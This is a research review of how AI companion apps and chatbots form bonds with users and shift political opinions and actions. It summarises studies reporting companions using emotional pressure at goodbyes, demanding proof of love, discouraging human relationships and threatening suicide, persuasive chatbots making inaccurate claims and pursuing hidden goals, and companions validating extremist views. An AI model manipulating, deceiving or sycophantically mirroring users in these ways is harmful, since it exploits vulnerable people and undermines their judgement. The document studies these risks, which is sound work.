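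*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to try to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Most commonly, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon or implied that leaving would hurt it. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, so the behaviour does not seem to be unavoidable in the technology.

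The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. When the companion simply said goodbye back, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. When it pleaded that it needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

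Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, while enjoyment and guilt did not. Among those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. De Freitas and colleagues also found that these tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling. A minute and a half of extra conversation does not amount to dependence, but the experiment shows that people feel some social obligation to a program they started talking to 15 minutes earlier.

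AI companions can behave more extremely in long relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One companion kept asking a woman to prove that she loved it. Another objected to a user's real boyfriend and sent her notifications asking why she was with him. When one woman tried to end the relationship, her companion threatened suicide. Another woman almost kept an app she no longer needed because her companion's farewell made her doubt her decision. When she logged in again several years later, the companion wrote that it had missed her.

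These cases show what can happen but not how often it happens. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted online about their AI relationships, and those people may have had unusually intense experiences. Another user had based the companion that threatened suicide on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from that persona rather than from a company's plan to keep customers.

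The apps' design adds to the pressure. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five widely used companion apps, before and after paying for a subscription. All five contained many "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. In HiWaifu, closing a chat brings up a prompt to talk to similar characters. Replika keeps a diary for its character, which makes the character seem to have a life while the app is closed.

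### Which results resemble grooming?

The closest match between the scams and the chatbot trial is self-disclosure. Whitty's interviewees told scammers secrets they had never told anyone else, and the trial participants were comfortable confiding even in a cold chatbot. But disclosure may not strengthen the bond the way it does in the fraud models. *Living with AI Companions*, which surveyed Character.ai users twice, about a year apart, found that heavier use predicted more disclosure later, but disclosure did not predict heavier use.

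Reliance also matches, since a victim who already takes a partner's advice is easier to ask for something. But warmth increased reliance only slightly in the trial, and following a chatbot's advice about sleep is a much smaller step than sending it money. Separation distress is a partial match, since it resembles Judy's worry when the scammer's emails stopped but is far milder.

The evidence is weaker on exclusivity, where the chatbot crowds out other people. *Living with AI Companions* found that people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, but this may be because people with little company use chatbots more. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem with an experiment in which they paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (by 0.1 standard deviations) and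 saw more people in person.

Most of these participants used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks, and some said they used to ask friends or colleagues for that help. AI had apparently replaced some small everyday contacts, without anyone trying to isolate the user. In one of Chen and Hiniker's cases, a companion told a young woman that her parents might not understand her, which is much closer to what a groomer does.

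Other results have no clear counterpart in fraud. A scammer needs the victim to love one particular person, so a general interest in AI companionship would not help him. Victims kept paying because they expected a meeting or a marriage, whereas the trial participants knew the conversations would end after four weeks. The goodbye tactics look more like a scammer's response to a refusal, as when Pam's partner broke up with her, than like trust-building. None of these outcomes is a change in political opinion, and a bond may or may not make such a change easier.

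### The case for companionship

Attachment is not harmful in itself. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 77% of participants did not show the dependency pattern. Warm versions of the chatbot also put people in a slightly better mood after each conversation. Some evidence suggests that AI companions are no more habit-forming than other pastimes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

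Companions may also relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), led by the same researcher as the study of manipulative goodbyes, found that they did so about as well as interacting with another person. That would be a real benefit to someone with nobody to call in the middle of the night.

Longer studies are less encouraging. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 new university students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. The chatbot improved its users' mood, but only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The lead researcher suggests that people also need to give support, and a chatbot doesn't need any. Students have many potential friends around them, so the result may not apply to a housebound pensioner.

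Research on older people doesn't settle the question. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants and found no significant reduction in loneliness, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

Over a year, loneliness and using chatbots for companionship may each increase the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries. Increased use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on the broader measure later turned to chatbots more.

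The month of warm conversations in the British trial did not improve people's wellbeing either. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and people who discussed personal problems had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). The people who discussed personal problems were no worse off than those who had used the AI only once, so the conversations probably did little harm. The people most likely to be harmed may be those with the fewest other people to turn to. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with small social networks who turned to companions for emotional support. These users also have fewer friends who might notice if a companion began to influence them.

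## How far can a short conversation with a chatbot move political views?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how much a chatbot can influence people without a relationship, which gives a baseline for judging what a relationship adds. In these experiments, a participant rates a policy or a candidate before and after talking to an unfamiliar chatbot for about ten minutes.

### The largest experiments

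*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked to one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for the statement, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues, including housing, immigration and healthcare, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions.

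The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points, enough to take someone from mild opposition (45) to mild support (54). The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points overall and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. The second figure is probably larger partly because someone who starts at 20 has more room to move than someone who starts at 70.

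Some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of talking to it. GPT-4o moved participants 6.1 points with a message and 8.8 with a conversation, and the larger GPT-4.5 moved them 6.9 and 10.5. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, although their own estimates for GPT-4o imply a figure closer to 45%. The message takes about a minute to read and had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

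### Facts worked better than listening or stories

The researchers also randomly varied the model's strategy among eight options, two of which resemble the way people build rapport. In storytelling, the model relied on personal experiences and narratives. In deep canvassing, which human campaigners use on doorsteps, it drew out the user's views and listened before arguing. Another strategy was to present as many facts and as much evidence as possible, and a basic version simply told the model to be persuasive.

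The information strategy had the largest effect, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic version. The next most effective strategy was 0.9 points behind, so storytelling trailed information by at least that much. Deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic version.

The likely reason is the number of claims the AI made. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other strategies. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions of the AI they tested.

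Personal details helped much less, adding 0.4 points on average. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age and party.

These results are evidence against the theory that a chatbot wins people over by seeming to listen. But nine minutes is a short time to build rapport, and a model that uses half of its replies to ask questions has fewer left for arguments. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to tell true stories about. The experiments compared styles of talking among strangers, so we can't use them to judge how much a bond built over months would matter.

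### The most persuasive versions were less accurate

Across all the conversations, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate, according to an automated check that largely agreed with professional fact-checkers. Accuracy fell when the models used the information strategy. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that strategy, compared with 78% otherwise. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

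David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model pushed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making things up (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Users can't easily tell when a chatbot is making false claims. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) found almost no relationship between the share of a partner's claims that were false and people's sense that the partner had lied. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones. An operator may make a companion less truthful just by asking it to be as convincing as possible, even without wanting it to lie.

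### Candidates are harder to sell in some countries than others

Opinions about politicians might be more fixed than opinions about policies. In a study summarised by Waldron, Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested this in three national elections, using chatbots that argued for one of the leading candidates. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

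The effect may have been small in the United States because Americans had heard about Trump for nearly a decade, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new. This fits the importance of information in persuasion, and earlier research suggests that people are easier to persuade about candidates they know less well. But the experiments did not test this explanation, and strong party loyalty could also account for the small effect. Under either explanation, a companion would probably influence votes for a local councillor more than votes for president.

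The chatbots in these elections were mostly polite and relied on evidence, and they became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. So disclosing a chatbot's intent does not necessarily cancel its influence, though we can't tell whether disclosure reduced that influence without an uninformed group for comparison.

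### Some models persuade better, and facts don't help all of them

The size of the shift also depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured support as the share of people who backed a policy rather than as an average rating, so their figures are not directly comparable with those above. In their second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed this share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking may have changed.

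Here, the information strategy made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Averaged over all models, it made no clear difference. This may be because newer models already use plenty of facts without being asked, so the instruction only displaces other effective tactics.

The researchers had another AI rate 4,790 conversations for the chatbot's use of ten strategies. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association with changes of opinion. Validating the user's concerns was also associated with larger changes, and open argument with smaller ones. Citing sources and numbers had no association with the size of the change.

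This is the best evidence in these experiments that rapport might help, but it is weak. The researchers did not assign the strategies at random, and a chatbot may well affirm users who are already changing their minds and argue with those who are resisting. Citing a source is different from making a claim, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the idea that making more claims persuades more people. It shows that telling a model to present many facts does not reliably make it persuasive.

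### Debating champions lost to the AI until it slowed down

A chatbot that moves opinion by nine points might still do no better than a good human campaigner. To compare the two, Hackenburg and colleagues paired participants with either an AI or a human for a text chat, without telling them which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had voted on which policies to argue and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing, and the best of them could win £1,000.

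Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the debaters by 8.3. The AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. After this, those debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, still about four points less than the AI.

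A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

They conclude that the volume of information explains most of the AI's advantage. Across the human and AI groups, persuasiveness rose closely with the number of claims. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But slowing the AI down, besides changing its claims, made people feel less understood, by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, and learn less, by 11.8 points. Weaker rapport could therefore explain some of the lost persuasion.

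A chatbot posing as a person on a dating app has to write short messages and wait before it replies, as the AI did in the week-long texting trial with a hidden request. It therefore gives up the speed that let AI beat the debaters, an advantage that an openly artificial companion keeps. It could still match a well-coached champion debater, who is presumably more persuasive than most campaign volunteers.

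### Most of the effect fades

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after both sets of experiments. The table shows the effects in points on the 100-point scale.

| Who or what did the persuading | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 200-word message from GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 after one month |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, ten issues | 8.8 | 3.2 after one month |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, wider set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 after one month |
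| AI in the comparison with experts | 12.9 | 1.9 after five to ten months |
| Humans in the same comparison | 7.3 | 0.4 after five to ten months, which could be chance |

A month after a nine-minute conversation, 36–42% of its effect remained, similar to the result in Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment. That is a lot for such a short chat, since people must have seen plenty of other news in the meantime.

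However, the advantage of conversation over a written message had almost disappeared, falling from about three points to less than one, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference. The extra persuasion from talking seems to fade faster than the persuasion from the argument itself.

In the comparison with experts, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. An operator would therefore have to hold the conversation close to the vote or repeat it. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

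### Why one study found no benefit from dialogue or tailoring

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came to a different conclusion about conversation. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on politics in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

- a single general message
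- a single message tailored to the participant's background
- a direct argument over six exchanges
- a "motivational interview" of six exchanges, in which it asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves

Most of the approaches moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring the message nor using dialogue moved it more than the general message did. The motivational interview was often the least effective, and it had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

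The findings on tailoring mostly agree. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also found that tailored messages from GPT-4 had no advantage. Neither study was likely to detect a gain as small as the 0.4 points found in the larger British experiments. The motivational interview result also fits the poor result for deep canvassing, since both approaches left less time for argument by drawing out the other person's views.

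The disagreement about dialogue is harder to explain, but the design of the American experiments accounts for much of it. Argyle and colleagues were testing whether thinking actively about an argument makes it more convincing, so they tried to keep the argument the same in every condition. If conversation persuades mainly because it lets the AI make more claims, holding the argument constant removes most of that advantage. Their result would then show that interaction adds little by itself, which is compatible with the British finding.

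The American experiments could also have missed an advantage for conversation as large, proportionally, as the one in Britain, because they could reliably detect only differences between strategies of about 1.5 points or more. If a message moves people by 3 points and conversation is 45% better, the difference is about 1.4 points. The older model and the highly divisive topics may explain why all the effects in the American experiments were smaller.

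This suggests that chatting about politics helps a companion AI persuade by giving it more chances to make its case, not because the chat format has any special power. A user who talks to it every day gives it many more chances.

### Changing opinions and prompting action are different

All of these experiments measured opinions, but campaigns often need people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted only those who finished signing. They also told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone, which makes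 this one of the closer tests of a chatbot with a hidden goal.

In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. In the second, with nearly 10,000 people and newer models, the increase was 19.7 points. Participants also gave slightly more money to the organisation behind the petition.

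The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With so few versions to compare, a moderate correlation could still exist. These correlations are across versions of the AI, not individual people, so they don't mean that people signed petitions they disagreed with.

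The strategies themselves give a clearer picture. The table shows some of the eight from the second experiment.

| Strategy | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Combination of all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but produced the fewest signatures. Even so, they raised the signing rate by 16 points, only 4.4 points less than commitment-building did. Having a conversation that ended in a request seems to have mattered more than the technique. Facts about the action itself can also prompt people to act. In the comparison with experts, an AI that explained what a donation to Save the Children would achieve raised about three times as much extra money as professional canvassers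 did.

The two effects also occurred mostly in different people. The AI changed opinions mainly among those who had not supported the petition, which political scientists call persuasion, and got signatures mainly from those who already did, which they call mobilisation. An animal lover, for example, may already believe that pigs suffer and only need a reason to sign the petition today.

### Why this matters for the comparison with fraud

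A scammer wants the victim to send money and doesn't care about their opinions. So the petition experiments resemble fraud more closely than the opinion experiments do, and the lessons of fraud research for politics probably apply best to mobilisation.

The petition experiments also tested a technique that some romance scammers use, called foot-in-the-door, which builds from small commitments to larger ones. It worked within minutes and without any romance, but only slightly better than most of the alternatives.

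This changes which political aims we should worry about. Turning a conservative into a socialist is the harder task for a companion chatbot, and would take methods more like a debater's than a scammer's. Getting a sympathetic user to sign a petition, donate or turn out to vote requires no change of mind, so an experiment that measured only opinions could miss the companion's influence entirely. Persuading a half-hearted supporter of the other side to stay at home might work similarly, but this is a guess, because the researchers tested only requests to do something.

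Participants in these experiments also gave up little. Signing a petition takes a minute and an email address, and the donations came out of small bonuses that the researchers had provided. A romance fraud victim may hand over savings or borrowed money. Voting demands something in between, and it usually happens hours or days after a conversation, whereas participants could sign straight away. In the donation experiment, the effect had disappeared when participants made a new decision about giving about four and a half months later. We can't infer from these results whether a chatbot can get someone to vote.

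### Participants had a reason to keep talking

The main limit of all these experiments is that they paid people to take part. Argyle and colleagues paid $3 and required six exchanges before anyone in the interactive groups could move on. In the large British experiments, participants qualified for their fee after two exchanges, yet the average conversation lasted seven. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that people found the discussion engaging. It is some evidence of that, but these people had signed up for a study and set aside time for it.

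People outside a survey mostly decline invitations to talk to a chatbot, as Chen and colleagues found with their adverts. The effects in this section apply to people who have agreed to talk and who stay on the subject. Participants also heard only one side. During an election, the other side would be talking to the same voters, perhaps through an equally persuasive chatbot.

Paid participants may also give the answers they think researchers want. This could inflate the ratings they give straight after a conversation, but it can't explain all of the change in opinion, because some of it was still there months later.

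An AI companion would avoid part of the problem because its users talk to it without being paid, but they come for company. If it answered a complaint about the mayor with 25 facts about the council budget, it would be using the style that worked best in most of these experiments, but its user would probably find that odd. Its usual warm, brief replies would seem more natural but leave room for fewer claims. Experiments with strangers can't show whether the user's trust could make up for the missing facts.

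## Does an existing relationship make a chatbot more politically persuasive?

Researchers could test this directly by letting one group of people build a bond with a chatbot over several months before it argues for a policy, and having another group hear the same arguments from an unfamiliar chatbot. If the bond helped, the first group's opinions would move further. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The AI Security Institute has studied AI influence with nearly 100,000 participants, but Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, presents persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities. The evidence on how they combine comes from studies that each cover only part of the question.

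### How a bond could help

The widower in the earlier example talks to a companion app every evening while his town prepares to vote on a tram line. The most obvious advantage for the app's operator is how often it can reach him. A campaigner may get only one conversation with him on his doorstep, whereas he starts a conversation with the app himself every night.

This would matter most if the effects of repeated conversations added up. Suppose each conversation about the tram moves his opinion by 9 points and 40% of any shift survives each month, which is roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found for single conversations. If the app raised the subject once a month, the total shift straight after each conversation would grow from 9 points to 12.6, then 14, and level off at 15, falling to 6 just before the next conversation. On these assumptions, repetition does more to maintain the shift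 than to increase it. But the assumptions are untested, and later conversations might have less effect if he gets bored with the subject.

He may also be less suspicious of the app than of a leaflet from the tram's builder, because he has no reason to think the app gains anything from a tram. The app also has a lot of information about him. If he has complained that his bad knee makes it hard to walk to the hospital, the app can mention the hospital stop and leave out the traffic figures.

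He may also be reluctant to disagree. Many people in the experiment on manipulative goodbyes were polite even to a companion they had just met, and arguing back could feel rude to him after a year of evening talks. But he could tell the app he agrees and still vote against the tram.

Finally, he may come to treat the app as a trusted source and accept its judgement without checking. Some evidence suggests that people start to use chatbots this way. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one three-week study, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family.

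However, most people who chose the sycophantic style did so because it made them feel understood, not because they thought it gave better advice. Feeling understood may not make them easier to persuade, since many people have friends who understand them well but whose views on tax they would never adopt.

### Why it might make no difference

In most of the experiments on single conversations, much of the persuasive effect came from information, and a bond doesn't give the chatbot any more facts. An unfamiliar chatbot may also change people's views for some time. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a short discussion could make people judge violations of moral norms more leniently or more harshly, and that the effect was larger two weeks later. Political opinions mostly drifted back in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so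 changes in moral judgements may last longer. But if one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can have a lasting effect, a relationship has less to add.

Many users also expect a companion to take their side. Criticism of a user's favourite politician is normal on a news site, but it would stand out coming from a companion that has agreed with them for months.

A user might feel betrayed by a chatbot that seems politically biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested the effects of this perception. Participants who received the stronger of two treatments rated the chatbot 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive than the comparison group did. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (by 0.20) and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less (by 0.10).

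These effects are fairly small, and the participants had no existing relationship with the chatbot. Someone attached to a companion chatbot might forgive a political remark that would put off a stranger, or might resent it much more.

### Warmth and personal details did not help a stranger

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested a warm tone and knowledge of the user, two things that a companion would bring to a political conversation. They told 407 people about Harborview, an invented city considering automatic flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, chatted with an AI that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

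Every version of the AI had the same arguments. The warm versions added greetings, praise and emojis. The tailored versions explained the arguments with comparisons to the participant's job, studies or hobbies, so a gardener might read about drainage in flower beds.

The plain version, which was neither warm nor tailored, was the most persuasive, as measured by the change in participants' confidence. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made the AI less persuasive. Adding both restored its persuasiveness, but not beyond the plain version's level. The version people used made no detectable difference to what they decided. In all four groups, most of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

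This is good evidence that a friendly style alone does not persuade people, but much weaker evidence about friendship. Praise from an unfamiliar chatbot can sound like a sales technique, while a user may hardly notice it from a companion they have known for a year. Participants also had no prior opinion about Harborview, whereas most voters have some opinion about immigration.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more were more persuaded by it and more likely to follow it. This seems to support the idea that people are more persuaded by sources they trust, but trust was measured after the conversation, so some people may have trusted the AI because it had convinced them. Neither warmth nor tailoring affected persuasion by changing how much people trusted the AI.

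The tailoring result agrees with the large British experiments and suggests that the remark about the hospital stop is less valuable than it sounds. However, these experiments used details such as age, party and hobbies, whereas a companion chatbot may know what a user is afraid of.

### Studies of repeated contact

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. About 1,000 of its participants discussed politics with the AI every weekday. They chose from 25 policy questions, and the AI always argued in favour of the policy. They rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation.

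Because the chatbot's warmth varied at random, the researchers can check whether the warm versions changed opinions more than the cold ones, and whether the gap widened as people became attached. Once a week, participants also talked with the AI about a moral dilemma and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, so the trial could show whether a bond affects opinions and actions differently.

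Kirk and colleagues reserved these results for a separate paper, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In their published results, people liked the warm versions more but found them no more helpful than the cold ones (a difference of 0.2 points out of 100). If people change their minds because they learn something useful, warmth may not add much to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

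Even the full results will need careful interpretation, because the steering vector that made the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic. If the warm versions turn out to be less persuasive, the reason could be that they kept conceding the user's objections. A warm chatbot that defended its position might be more persuasive.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) also studied repeated contact, following 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations in spring 2025. The researchers assigned each person one of four language models and one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) for the whole month. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and how human the AI seemed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity. The researchers published the 3,080 conversations as a dataset.

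The dataset could show whether people feel more or less persuaded over the weeks, but not how much a relationship adds to persuasion. Everyone talked to an AI, so no comparison group can account for the effect of climate news during those weeks. Asking people whether they have changed their minds is also less reliable than asking for their opinion before and after.

The conversations also had little in common with companionship. Hidden instructions told the AI to point out fallacies in the user's first message and never to let the user change the subject. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered ended up in the final dataset, and they were presumably the ones who minded this approach least.

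A smaller study, *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), is closer to the case of a companion with a hidden goal. The researchers built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for a month, for about 75 hours in total. Day had a goal for each conversation, which participants did not know about at first. In interviews afterwards, the researchers gradually revealed Day's goals, its instructions and the profiles it had built of the participants.

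Participants noticed many of Day's attempts to steer the conversation, and one said, "It has a mind of its own." Some felt pushed when it kept asking for more detail about feelings, and thought it was taking over when it said it was bored and wanted to change the subject. They also pushed back, for example by giving minimal answers or testing it with nonsense.

The revelation made some participants feel more in control and left others disenchanted. This split suggests that not every user would feel betrayed by a hidden agenda. But Day's goals concerned the conversation itself, and people may care much more about a hidden political aim. A political remark can also be harder to spot than a sudden change of subject. The study had only 22 participants, too few to show how common each reaction is.

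### AI companions gave way to extremist users

The studies so far used chatbots that researchers had built or adapted. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that works on extremism, tested commercial ones, including companions that people already use. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) compared ten chatbots: three AI companions (Character.ai, Replika and Nomi), six mainstream general-purpose chatbots, and Arya, a chatbot from Gab, a social network known for its far-right users.

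Two analysts posed as users who raised antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant ideas. These users were either only curious about the ideas, already convinced of them, or thinking about acting on them. Each conversation ran for up to ten prompts. The first two were fixed, and for the rest the analysts followed a guide but could write their own messages.

The analysts scored about 1,800 replies, 180 from each system, for risk on a scale from 1 (clearly rejected the harmful idea) to 5 (endorsed or assisted harm). They also classified each reply by type, such as "uncritical validation", in which the chatbot affirmed the user's view without challenging it.

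| System | Type | Average risk score | Uncritical validation | Replies scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 49% | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 43% | 6 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 21% | 5 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 1.9 | 24% | 14 |
| Llama, through Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 19% | 3 |
| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 1.4 | 3–7% | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 1.4 | 3–7% | 0 |
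| Grok | General-purpose | 1.3 | 3–7% | 2 |
| Claude | General-purpose | 1.1 | 3–7% | 0 |
| Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 16% | 162 |

The companions averaged 2.0 and the mainstream general-purpose chatbots 1.5. Only three of the nine mainstream systems were companions, but they produced 33 of that group's 54 high-risk replies. Product type does not fully explain the difference, because the companions varied widely. Nomi produced two-thirds of their high-risk replies, while Character.ai scored lower than Gemini and Llama and most often challenged the user.

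The companion chatbots wrote like friends, with replies that averaged 61 words, compared with 393 for the general-purpose chatbots, and often ended with a question. The analysts saw Nomi begin by rejecting extremist claims and end by repeating them. In one conversation, it had adopted the user's misogynistic views by the tenth prompt. Replika sometimes changed the subject. For example, when an analyst suggested that Jews who stayed silent about the war in Gaza were complicit in crimes, it thanked the analyst for a pair of jeans.

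Seven of Nomi's high-risk replies encouraged lawful political action, a category that includes protesting, local organising and supporting fringe candidates. Dukić and colleagues report that no system encouraged violence and nearly all argued against it when it came up, although some replies left it unchallenged.

Across the nine mainstream systems, the average risk score rose from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi's score rose from 1.4 to 2.9 and Replika's from 1.6 to 2.4, and these two increases account for about half of the overall rise. Claude's score did not rise. The analysts could press harder once a chatbot had validated a harmful idea, so some of the rise may reflect their messages rather than safeguards weakening on their own.

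The gap between companions and other chatbots may also depend partly on how ISD set up the test. It gave the companions traits including loyal, edgy and judgement-free. Users often choose such traits, so the test is realistic, but a stricter companion might have argued back more. Dukić and colleagues urge caution because they tested only three companions. Developers have since released newer versions of several of the models.

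### Giving way is the reverse of converting

The ISD test measured what chatbots wrote to analysts playing the part of users, so it could not show whether they changed users' beliefs. Nomi's score rose over ten prompts because the chatbot moved towards the user's views, whereas persuasion would require changing those views.

This is almost the opposite of what an operator with a hidden goal would want. Suppose the tram's builder pays for a companion to promote the line, and the widower grumbles that trams are noisy. A companion like the ones in the test would probably agree with him. To help the builder, it would have to keep supporting the line without losing the agreeable manner the widower likes.

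The conversations with a curious user are more relevant to persuasion because that user is still undecided. The companions averaged 2.1 in these conversations, compared with 1.5 for the general-purpose chatbots. If someone asks whether a conspiracy theory might have some truth to it and a trusted companion agrees, the companion may help create a belief. The test cannot show how often this would happen with real people.

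Arya is a better model of a chatbot with a political aim. Three-quarters of its replies encouraged or escalated the extremist idea, and it often added conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned. Its average score did not rise during the conversations because it started very high. Arya is a general-purpose chatbot, not a companion, which suggests that what an operator builds into a chatbot can affect its politics far more than whether it acts as a friend.

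### Does agreement make people more extreme?

If companions mostly give way to users, the more likely danger is that they unintentionally reinforce opinions users already hold. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a research proposal, suggests that talking an issue through with an AI might moderate people's views, or that a sycophantic AI might mirror their views and make them more extreme.

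The proposal cites 2025 experiments by Rathje and colleagues as evidence for mirroring. In these experiments, sycophantic AI models made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. People often preferred the sycophantic models, so a company that gives users what they like could unintentionally reinforce their opinions.

Other experiments found that talking to an AI moderated people's views. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration, while a comparison group talked about something else. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days. The researchers found no sign that the AI could make people more confident, even when it was told to.

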